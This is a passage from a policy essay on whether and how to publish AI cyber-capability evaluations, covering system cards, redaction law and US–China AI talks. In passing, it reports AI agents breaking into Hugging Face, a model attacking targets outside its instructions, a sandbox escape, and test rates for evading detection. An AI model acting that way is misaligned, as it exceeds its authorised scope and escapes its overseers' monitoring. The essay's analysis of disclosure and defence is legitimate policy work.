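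A rival would still have learned that OpenAI believed it had a model that could attack well-protected systems largely on its own. But the label doesn't show which of the level's two conditions Astra met, the one about zero-days in many hardened systems or the one about new kinds of attack. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, gave reporters a one-sentence description that fits the first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). So a coarse disclosure soon becomes more specific if officials or executives take questions.

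The label also leaves out speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's attack on a browser first worked after 29 hours. The company's experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also turned ordinary user access into full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Network defenders in any country, including a rival's, could use those numbers.

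If OpenAI had published only the word "Critical", the public would have lost the chance to question that rating. Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, yet OpenAI based the rating partly on attacks against targets it calls hardened. The two companies may define "hardened" differently. Readers can see the discrepancy because OpenAI included Irregular's finding in its card.

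They also couldn't have judged whether Astra can break into "many" systems, as the first condition requires, because OpenAI's account of its expert-led tests describes just two targets, the browser and the operating system.

Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so the label is less informative each time the company uses it. The median times of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy differed by more than a day, but OpenAI has no higher label to mark that kind of improvement. A rival, like the public, would learn the most from the first announcement and very little from later ones.

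The label may well be enough for a hospital that only needs to decide whether to install updates faster, but someone checking whether OpenAI applied its own rule properly needs more than the label.

### Removing methods and failures

OpenAI left product names, exact configurations and explanations of how the exploits worked out of the Astra card because some systems might still be unpatched. Irregular did the same with its findings, which included a flaw in a widely used open-source database that could let an attacker with network access to the database run commands on the server.

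This kind of redaction also withholds useful information from defenders. An administrator who knew that the flaw was in their own database could have cut off outside access to it while waiting for a fix. But naming the database would also have shown attackers where to look, and many administrators would not have acted in time. Most people in the debate seem to accept that defenders go without this warning so that attackers don't get it either.

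Removing the test methods is harder to justify, because scores can be badly misleading without them. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a 2023 flaw and the patch for it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but then took control of the program using a different one, from 2024, that it recalled. The benchmark gives full credit for taking control, so OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score may be inflated. Without the warning, readers at home and abroad would probably have accepted the 100% score as accurate.

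The browser test has the same problem. If OpenAI had cut the part about the missing protections, readers would have seen a successful attack after 29 hours and not known that it took 41 hours to beat the version people use.

Publishing methods also lets evaluators correct each other. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of browser flaws, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI built a better check and told the benchmark's maintainer. Readers of the card now know to be careful with older scores from the public grader.

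### A full report for some readers

A publisher can avoid choosing between detail and safety by writing two versions, and several private channels already exist for sharing the fuller one. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that all six of the Forum's member companies have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Many developers also have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government, including CAISI. Banks, power companies and other industries already exchange warnings about attacks through older centres.

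Meserole asked the government to clarify what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. He also asked when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to an agency. A company will presumably write a less candid report if it expects the report to become public.

If there is a public summary and a restricted full version, a rival can read the summary and learns that there is a fuller version to steal. The public has to trust that the summary is fair. Cleared readers could help by saying publicly whether it is, without revealing the rest, but that only works if some are independent of both the developer and the government. For the classified American benchmark, officials choose the outside readers.

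The first choice of readers can also easily be too narrow. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that they could share findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had been pressing privately for a change like this, because the programme excluded most financial supervisors. Supervisors without access to the findings can't ask banks to fix the problems described in them.

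### A hash now, the report later

A hash commitment, like the ones Anthropic published for its bug reports, lets a publisher keep a document secret and still prove later that it existed. Anthropic's ledger works in stages, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains:

- Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash and a date.
- Once the report has gone out, it adds the status, the discovery date and any severity ratings.
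- When the disclosure window closes, it names the software and the type of flaw.

The hashed document includes the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the original severity ratings. Anthropic therefore can't rewrite a finding unnoticed if the flaw turns out to be less serious than the company first claimed.

The method would need an adjustment for test scores. Suppose AISI wanted to commit to the number of times a model finished a range in ten attempts. There are only eleven possible answers, so if the wording was predictable, a foreign analyst could hash all eleven sentences and see which one matched. AISI would have to add a long random string to the sentence before hashing it, and keep the string secret until it published the result. With 128 random bits, the analyst would have about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities to try for each answer. A bug report or a long assessment usually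 doesn't need the random string, because its text is already hard enough to guess.

A dishonest publisher could also commit to all eleven answers and later open only the one that suited it. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes makes this easier to spot, because commitments it withdraws or never opens stay on the ledger. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Proving when a commitment became public therefore requires a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time.

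A rival can still count the entries in a ledger of hashes. By November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 of them, enough to estimate how quickly Anthropic was finding flaws and how serious it thought they were. Defenders get even less, because they can't work out from a hash what to patch. Hashes are useful for holding the publisher to account later. An evaluator could publish a summary and a hash of the full report now, then release the report in a year or two so that readers could check whether the summary had been fair.

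### What the law requires, and what developers may remove

Some developers no longer have a completely free choice. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties, two of them public. Developers covered by each duty must:

- publish a framework on their website for managing severe risks
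- publish a report before or when they make a new frontier model available
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents

The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and to disclose whether outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that a system card can satisfy this requirement. Since a summary is enough, a developer could probably leave out most of its scores.

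Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may redact its public documents without prior official approval to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature gives greater transparency as an aim but adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

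The incident reports have a smaller audience. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they are exempt from California's public records law, but state officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The exemption prevents both foreign embassies and local journalists from obtaining the reports through a records request.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, so a company should be able to use much the same documents for both. As in California, the developer makes the redactions, on similar grounds, and must explain them as far as security permits. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement, which in New York includes a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

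The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential reporting to a regulator. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of cyber offence, along with three other risks, and give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose such risks. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

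The signatory prepares the summary and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safety or security measures. Unlike California, the Code doesn't require signatories to explain these omissions to the public. But the AI Office has the detailed report and can compare it with the summary, whereas California doesn't routinely review the full text behind a redacted system card.

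### Sorting six items from a system card

The middle view is useful only if people can agree on which items belong in which category. The table sorts six items like those in the Astra card.

| Item | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark, with the previous model's score | Publish | Anyone with access to the model can measure it |
| Hours the model needed to break into a browser | Publish | Defenders can compare them with their own response times |
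| Details of flaws without a fix | Delay | Most of the danger passes once people install the fix |
| Prompts and tools that got the best performance | Restrict | Others could use them to get more out of their own models |
| Defences that the model failed to beat | Publish | Defenders learn what still works |
| Wording of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) | Restrict | Anyone could reuse them |

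The unpatched flaws are the easiest to classify, although people can disagree about how long to wait, especially for devices that rarely get updates. The public benchmark score is harder to classify than it looks, because the reason in the table doesn't apply to a model like Mythos Preview. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could run that model, so the system card gave rivals a number they would have struggled to get themselves. The case for publishing the score depends on how much the public gains from the comparison.

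The figures in hours are useful to a foreign planner as well as to a hospital. They also come from very few attempts, so a publisher might reasonably prefer to give a range.

Restricting the prompts and tools may achieve very little. Carlini and colleagues described their whole method for finding flaws. They put the program in an isolated environment, had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and told it, more or less, to find a vulnerability. A final run of the model checked whether each report was real and important. A competent foreign team could have thought of this itself. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra worked at a very high effort setting, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Readers need those details to interpret the result. A specially trained version of the model or an expensive private toolkit would be a better candidate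 for restriction.

OpenAI can publish how often Astra refuses forbidden requests without publishing the jailbreak prompts that worked. Researchers could learn from a prompt's wording once OpenAI has fixed the jailbreak, but the same prompt might still work on another company's model. It seems sensible to share the prompt only through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel until the other members have checked their own models.

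The model's failures are the hardest results to sort into what to publish and what to withhold. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was far better at most other things. A bank could take this as a reason to spend more on monitoring, and so could a foreign ministry that expected an American attack. Withholding the figure would keep useful information from both, and there are many more banks than hostile ministries.

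Developers also have an interest in withholding embarrassing failures. A company can describe such a failure as too sensitive to publish, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is. California's rule at least makes the company give a reason, although the company can keep it vague if a fuller explanation would reveal what it removed.

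## The case for letting rivals see

A country may also gain when a rival reads about its AI models, although classification, delay and redaction are all meant to limit the harm from foreign readers. Knowing about a capability may deter the rival. Separately, seeing the capability's limits may calm it.

Both ideas come from the study of weapons and diplomacy, and they need some adjustment before they fit a system card.

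### When a state gains by revealing a secret

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The Soviets haven't announced the device yet, so it deters nobody, and an American bomber sets it off.

Real weapons often have the opposite problem, because announcing them makes them less useful. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study military capabilities that depend on secrecy. If a state reveals one, its rival may find a way to blunt it, but a rival that doesn't know about the capability misreads the balance of power and has no reason to be impressed. Green and Long argue that states can benefit from revealing such capabilities during a long peacetime competition, whereas most earlier scholars thought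 they had little to gain.

James Holmes, who teaches maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, writes in *Article Review 145* (2020) that states in peacetime compete for opinion at home, among allies and in hostile capitals, and that people tend to side with whoever looks likely to win. Secrecy may decide a battle, but a state may gain more from looking strong now than it would lose in a war that might never happen.

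According to Green and Long, a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the rival may not be able to counter it. Duplication presumably matters because a state that loses one way of doing a job can then fall back on another.

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality, which is a simplification and not Green and Long's own formula. Let V be the military value of the capability and G the political gain from revealing it. Let q be the chance that the rival finds an effective countermeasure, and r the share of the lost value that the state can replace by other means. Revealing pays if

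G > q × (1 − r) × V

A capability that is easy to duplicate has a high r, and one that is hard to counter has a low q. Both make the right-hand side smaller, so a modest political gain is enough to justify revealing the capability.

Green and Long test their theory on American efforts during the Cold War to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The history also shows how hard it is to tell why a rival changed its behaviour. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to American shores. Later the Soviet navy kept them in protected waters near home. Holmes gives improved Western tracking as a reason, but longer-range missiles had also made this possible, and the Soviets had long preferred defence.

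Another possible cost of revealing a capability is that it spreads. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate this risk of technological diffusion.

### A model's general skill and a single flaw

A model's general skill at hacking meets both conditions fairly well. If a rival fixes the flaws the model found in one program, the model's owner can use it to search another program, or the same one again. The rival can install updates faster and divide up its networks, but that takes years and never covers everything. Even the maintainers who received Anthropic's bug reports, with instructions for reproducing each flaw, had fixed only about 12% of the flaws by November.

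Disclosing one unpatched flaw is different, because a rival that learns where it is can disconnect the affected machines the same day and repair them when a fix arrives. The flaw may also have been the only way into a particular target.

To illustrate how large the difference can be with invented numbers, suppose that in both cases the military value, V, is 100 and the political gain, G, is 10.

| What the state reveals | q | r | Expected loss | Gain of 10 is enough? |
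|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's general skill | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | Yes |
| The only known flaw in a target | 0.95 | 0.2 | 76 | No |
| One of many flaws in a target | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75 | Yes |

The last row is an exception to the usual rule about flaws. A state with many ways into a system could describe one and still get in through the others, although the description might lead the rival to those too.

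Holmes points out that a state can reveal some things about a weapon and hide others. For example, it can show that its missiles hit ships from a certain distance without revealing how the missiles work. Carlini and colleagues did something similar when they announced, without naming the phone, that Mythos Preview had found a way past a smartphone's lock screen.

The theory fits AI less well in one respect. Green and Long write about governments deciding whether to reveal their own secrets, whereas Anthropic is a private company that published the Mythos Preview card for its own reasons. The theory can help us judge whether publication served American interests, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's decision.

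### Deterrence

A published assessment could deter a rival in two ways. The rival might fear retaliation from a country that has the assessed model, or it might expect its own attacks to fail because defenders have already used the model to repair their software. Cyber range results are mainly relevant to retaliation, while Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox are better evidence for the effect on defense.

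Holmes quotes Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, who defined deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the opponent's belief in both, so deterrence disappears if any of the three is zero. A good test result may raise a rival's estimate of American capability, but it is no evidence that Washington would use the model, or even that it could on short notice. A rival that expects to hide its part in an attack will also worry less about retaliation.

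Another weakness is timing, because developers publish system cards when they have a product to launch. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The defence think tank CSBA treats the choice of what to reveal, how and when as an important part of competition between great powers. If a crisis began in February, a rival would already have seen a card published the previous September, and could not have learned anything from its publication about American resolve in that crisis.

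### Reassurance

The second argument does not depend on a threat. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, a foreign planner who had seen only the headlines could have imagined a model that breaks into anything. The card and AISI's report described a more limited model, which finished even a weakly defended range in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The same published result can help deter one rival by alarming it and reassure another, depending largely on what each believed beforehand. Suppose one planner expects a model to succeed about 10% of the time and another expects 90%, and each gives that expectation the weight of ten earlier trials. Their starting distributions are Beta(1,9) and Beta(9,1). After the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, these become Beta(4,16) and Beta(12,8). The first planner's estimate doubles to 20%, while the second's falls to 60%.

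The limits that reassure a rival also show it where to invest in defence. For example, Astra's weak result on evading detection might calm a foreign ministry but also persuade it to buy more monitoring, which would raise q in the inequality above. To reassure a rival this way, a country would have to give away the information it would most want to keep for military reasons.

Reassurance is also short-lived, because a newer version of a model may soon pass a test that the last one failed. A rival that knows about America's classified benchmarking has good reason to doubt that the published limits are the real ones.

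Publication may be more useful after an accident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. If an American agent did this in China, the US government could point to OpenAI's reports about agents that broke into Hugging Face, and to AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its instructions. Nobody could have written those documents to excuse the accident, because they existed before it. But a government that had ordered the attack could cite them too, so they make an accident more plausible without proving one.

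### Why a rival might believe the assessment

Governments expect each other to bluff, so Beijing would be sceptical of a boast aimed at it. But the Mythos Preview card was written for customers, regulators and security researchers, and it would have had to mislead all of them to mislead China.

Lying could also be expensive. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, so losing customers who discover that the model doesn't work as described probably matters more. Neither cost fully prevents exaggeration. A prosecutor would have more reason to pursue a company for hiding a danger than for overstating one, and customers without access to the restricted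 version can't easily check the company's claims.

Some rivals can repeat the tests. CyberGym is public, and anyone with access to a commercial model can run it on that model. Misuse filters may lower the result, but a rival that gets close to the published score knows that the developer didn't invent it. Rivals can't make this check when the model is restricted, like Mythos Preview, or the range is private, like Zero Energy.

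AISI's confirmation will also carry less weight in Beijing than in London. A Chinese analyst may see AISI as an office of a close American ally that has its own reasons to make American models look formidable. The analyst will also have heard Altman and others accuse Anthropic of using fear as marketing.

Military history gives a rival more reason to be suspicious of published assessments. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak on Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and guns on deck in plain view. American ships kept missiles inside the hull and looked much less impressive, although Holmes considers their technology far superior. Even specialists could be fooled, because nobody can look inside a rival's equipment in peacetime. Holmes thinks China now benefits from the same uncertainty about its new destroyers. A Chinese reader could easily suspect that an American benchmark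 chart, like the Soviet ships, makes a capability look more impressive than it is.

These documents are credible partly because nobody wrote them for rivals. If the White House began encouraging developers to publish impressive scores as a warning to China, and China found out, later system cards would look more like propaganda. A government can therefore benefit from this kind of disclosure more easily than it can organise it.

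### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, the month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which carries an AFP report, says Mythos Preview highlighted the cyber threat, but does not list the model among the subjects the two leaders discussed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from non-state actors.

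Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Later that month, the two leaders met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) adds that Bessent had earlier named uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as two of the risks under discussion. The White House document didn't specify which agencies would run the channel or what would count as an incident.

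In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments would each first need their own system for making companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

The Chinese side seems to have wanted to settle similar points. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the next round to cover what counts as a major risk, which incidents the two sides must report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. Published documents could help with the first topic, because negotiators could start from developers' definitions of dangerous cyber capability.

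On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials, who have kept their own framework from the American public, would then have to decide how much to tell China about testing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

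There seems to be no public report that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November. On 24 November, a commentary in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month.

### How much credit published results deserve

None of the public accounts of the talks credits a benchmark or range result with prompting them. The timing suggests a link, since the talks followed a spring in which the cyber skill of AI models became international news, but most of that news would have reached Beijing even if no scores had been published. Anthropic's decision to withhold a model because of its hacking ability would have been enough to worry a foreign government.

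By September there was also a more dramatic cause, the July break-in at Hugging Face. LaRoche mentioned the OpenAI hacks when he explained why a hotline might help, and Triolo thought an AI agent getting into websites without permission was a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Other experts gave hypothetical examples, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Disclosure probably helped here, because OpenAI and outside investigators published accounts of what the agents had done. But those accounts described an accident, and governments could want an incident channel without knowing how the same models scored on CyberGym.

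Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead gave him more room to approve the discussions. Published comparisons could have contributed to that belief, but they would then have influenced the American side, not the rival.

The talks fit neither argument especially well. Bessent's statements in May and September were mainly about non-state actors and uncontrolled agents, which threaten both countries. Two governments can cooperate against a shared danger without deterring or reassuring each other. To support that cooperation, publication only has to convince both governments that the danger is real. A threshold announcement or an incident report might do that as well as a full set of scores.

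This record contains even less evidence that publication deters rivals. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The report doesn't identify the attackers, so it doesn't show that deterrence of the Chinese state failed, but it does make it hard to claim that publication had visibly succeeded.

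### The risk of a race

The main objection to this view is that a rival who reads about a powerful model may respond by building one. International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which steps that make one country feel safer make another feel threatened, and the second country's response then threatens the first.

A gap between models is most likely to have this effect if the rival thinks it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A government in that position may see a chart of both models as a target. McGuire did not see a race as a reason to stop talking, because he thought dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

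The American reaction to Chinese models shows how natural it is to respond to a rival's capability by racing to stay ahead. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against those models, in the same interview where he praised the agreement on military decisions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. There is little reason to expect Chinese officials to respond more calmly to American capability. Their reported anxiety about Mythos Preview fits this account, but it would also fit deterrence, because both racing and deterrence start with fear.

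To separate these effects, one would have to look at what a rival does, and rule out other causes.

| Effect | Behaviour to look for | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Its hackers attack the publishing country less, but attack other countries as much as before | Better defences in the publishing country |
| Reassurance | Its officials lower their estimates of the threat or cancel emergency measures | Its own tests of the model |
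| Racing | It spends more on AI for cyber operations than it had already planned | Chip restrictions, or the release of the model itself |

Publication dates could help a little in working out what a rival government reacted to. AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December, nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. If a government changed its plans in September, it was probably reacting to the model or OpenAI's own card. If it changed them shortly after 1 December, the AISI result becomes a more likely cause. But governments change their budgets slowly, and other events in those months could easily obscure the cause.

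An internal document in which officials cited a published score and ordered a response would be much better evidence, but governments usually keep these documents secret for decades. Even such a document might not settle whether publication helped overall, because a rival could restrain its hackers this year and still pay for a better model next year.

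## Whether rivals learn more than they would find out anyway

A published assessment can deter, reassure or provoke a rival only if the rival learns something from it. An American model's CyberGym score saves Chinese engineers a few days' work if they can run the model themselves, but if nobody in China has access to the model, the score may be the best evidence their government has of its cyber capabilities.

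To judge what a document adds to a rival's knowledge, an analyst has to compare what the rival knows with what it would have known without the document. Nobody can observe what it would have known, but an analyst can go through the rival's other sources and ask what each would have supplied.

### The other ways to find out

A rival government without a published score can best replace it by opening an account with the developer. It can then run public benchmarks and also test the model on a copy of a particular network, which no system card covers.

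Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in China, and in 2025 it blocked companies under Chinese control, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. People there use it anyway. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which collects translated Chinese reactions to the April announcement, describes Chinese programmers as fans of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and reports that posts about Claude are all over social media.

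Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports accusations of use on a much larger scale. Anthropic says that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team ran large distillation campaigns against Claude, training their own models on its answers. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of doing this to American models, and Moonshot has not responded. Neither accuser is neutral, since Anthropic is a competitor and Kratsios works for a rival government. But if the accusations are even roughly right, some Chinese laboratories have had more than enough access to run any public benchmark. A government could get the same access through a middleman in a third country.

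But a rival that buys an account can test only the models on sale. Filters also block some requests, so the rival measures the model and its filters together.

A spy could get information that no publisher would release, such as unpublished test results, the date of a new checkpoint or the model's parameters. A government that had stolen the parameters could run any test it liked without filters, and would hardly need the system card. Outsiders can't judge how often such theft happens, since the thief won't announce it and the victim may not know. Publication can also make spying easier, because it identifies a company worth targeting and provides figures for checking a spy's reports.

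Leaks are less useful to rivals than they sound. In late March, Anthropic accidentally released nearly 2,000 source files from Claude Code. The files belong to the software around the model, and a reader could not work out from them how well Mythos Preview attacks a network. A security researcher cited by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, which ChinaTalk translates, thought the release had shortened the time adversaries would need to copy America's advantage, but that seems too strong. Separately, documents leaked to Fortune described a new class of model larger than Opus, until then Anthropic's biggest. A rival who read them would learn that the new model was coming, but not how often its attacks succeeded.

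Any government can read about Mythos Preview in the newspapers, but much of that coverage came from the published documents. Without the system card and AISI's report, a foreign official would still have read that Anthropic had a model it considered too dangerous to sell, but not that the model finished a test network in 3 of 10 attempts. Reporters with inside sources do add some information, such as the news on 7 April that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, but those sources rarely supply measurements.

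Rivals can also learn about a model from its price. The Chinese technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart noted that Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing partners $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes, and inferred that prices can rise when a model is strong enough. The commentator thought the new product tier mattered more than any single benchmark result. Price is only a rough guide to skill because it also reflects computing costs and what customers will pay. But Anthropic would have had to tell its partners the price even if it had published no scores.

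### Models on sale and models withheld

How much an analyst learns from the same result depends on access. AISI reported 3 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones. For an analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely, those runs reduce the standard deviation of the estimate (a measure of its spread) from 0.29 to 0.13.

Suppose a second analyst can use the model and has already run it 30 times on a very similar network, with 9 successes. Reading AISI's report lowers this analyst's standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.07, a reduction of about an eighth, whereas it cut the first analyst's by more than half.

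Even when a model is on general sale, a customer can't easily reproduce results from AISI's private ranges, especially those measured with the model's misuse filters off. A foreign government could build its own range and look for ways past the filters, but that would take time, and its results would not be directly comparable with AISI's.

When a developer withholds a model, the published assessment may be the only detailed source on its abilities that rivals can get without espionage. The same commentator, Cyber Zen Heart, wrote that Anthropic would not let readers use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is". This is largely right, though ten runs are too few to measure the model's strength exactly.

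Founder Park, another Chinese outlet, which writes for entrepreneurs, warned that if the best models stayed off the market, laboratories that had fallen behind could no longer distil them and would find it increasingly hard even to learn how they worked. If that is right, withholding a model sets a rival back much more than withholding the model's scores, but it also makes the scores more valuable.

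Mythos Preview did not stay exceptional for long. By 23 July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the best did so in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, according to NIST. A rival with access to one of these models could see for itself roughly what such a model can do. The April documents therefore gave readers at most about three and a half months' notice, which is useful for planning a budget or an emergency programme.

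### Evidence that Chinese readers used the documents

There was good reason to expect Chinese analysts to read these assessments. In *China's STI Operations* (2021), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe a professional state system for following foreign science and technology through open sources. They argue that China looks to open sources first, whereas American intelligence agencies tend to use them to support secret reporting. A system built to collect foreign research papers would be unlikely to overlook a free 240-page document about a model that had made headlines around the world. This inference from how the system works can't establish who read the document or what they did next.

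The direct evidence begins within days of the announcement, with reactions that ChinaTalk translated. They came from people who had read Anthropic's own material with some care, including its terms, prices and case histories. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the technology outlet X.PIN that if everything in Anthropic's technical post was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. Wen'an was exaggerating on purpose, and the researcher's considered view was that attackers could not yet use the published flaws to empty anyone's payment account. The important point, in this view, was how little expertise an attacker might soon need.

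ChinaTalk found little open doubt about Anthropic's claims in the Chinese technology press. This matters because a document can't change the beliefs of readers who dismiss it as marketing. But the commentators were writing for entrepreneurs, investors and consumers. Although their articles are good evidence that the documents circulated in China, they are poor evidence of what the government thought.

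China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC raised a concern closer to national policy when they pointed out that Chinese power, finance, government and healthcare systems depend heavily on open-source software and widely used operating systems in which Mythos Preview had found serious flaws. They argued that Glasswing members would get the details and fixes early, while Chinese vendors would have to search for the flaws alone. IDC advises technology companies, so its opinion carries some professional weight. But its argument relies only on the partner list and the fact that the model finds flaws, so it would be just as strong if Anthropic had never published a success rate.

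Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology, told a conference in Beijing that China must build its own equivalent of Mythos, which he called a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He claimed that the model had made finding flaws a hundred times faster, at much lower cost, and he praised the Americans for setting up Glasswing. OODA Loop gives no basis for the hundredfold figure, so it should be treated as Zhou's opinion. His company presumably hopes to benefit if China spends more on AI for cyber security. The speech is firm evidence that a prominent Chinese businessman wanted a national response, but it doesn't show that the government agreed or that any particular test persuaded him.

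In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Beijing company Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A laboratory needs published results to know when it has matched a model it can't use. In August, Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% for its new model, GLM-5.3 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anyone comparing that with the 83% for Mythos Preview has to take the second figure from Anthropic. This may be the clearest practical use of the card by a competitor, though the card didn't help anyone reach the score it set as a target.

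### What is known about officials

The best evidence about the Chinese government itself is an August 2026 Bloomberg report, which The Business Times carried. People familiar with the matter said officials in Beijing were concerned about the cyber capabilities of Mythos and other American models. The officials saw a possible offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes.

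Bloomberg presumably had some confidence in its sources, but they were anonymous, so a reader can't tell how senior the officials were or how many shared the concern. The sources may also have wanted Washington to hear about the concern before Xi's visit in September. China's foreign ministry referred questions elsewhere, and its commerce ministry did not respond.

The report doesn't connect the anxiety to a benchmark, a cyber range or a system card. Officials could have made both complaints knowing only that an American company had built a powerful hacking tool and was choosing who could use it. They were drafting responses, such as sanctions, that depended on what Washington did to Chinese companies, but they were not preparing immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, thought Beijing also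 feared that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with the US government.

In September the head of China's spy agency warned that AI could jeopardise national security, according to an AFP report carried by Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). This is better evidence of official concern because the speaker holds office and spoke in public, but AFP's summary of the warning names no model. Officials also had other reasons for concern by then. A small team in California had just said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, listed jumps in capability, incidents that acted as warning shots and the automation of AI research as reasons the subject had risen on the government's agenda.

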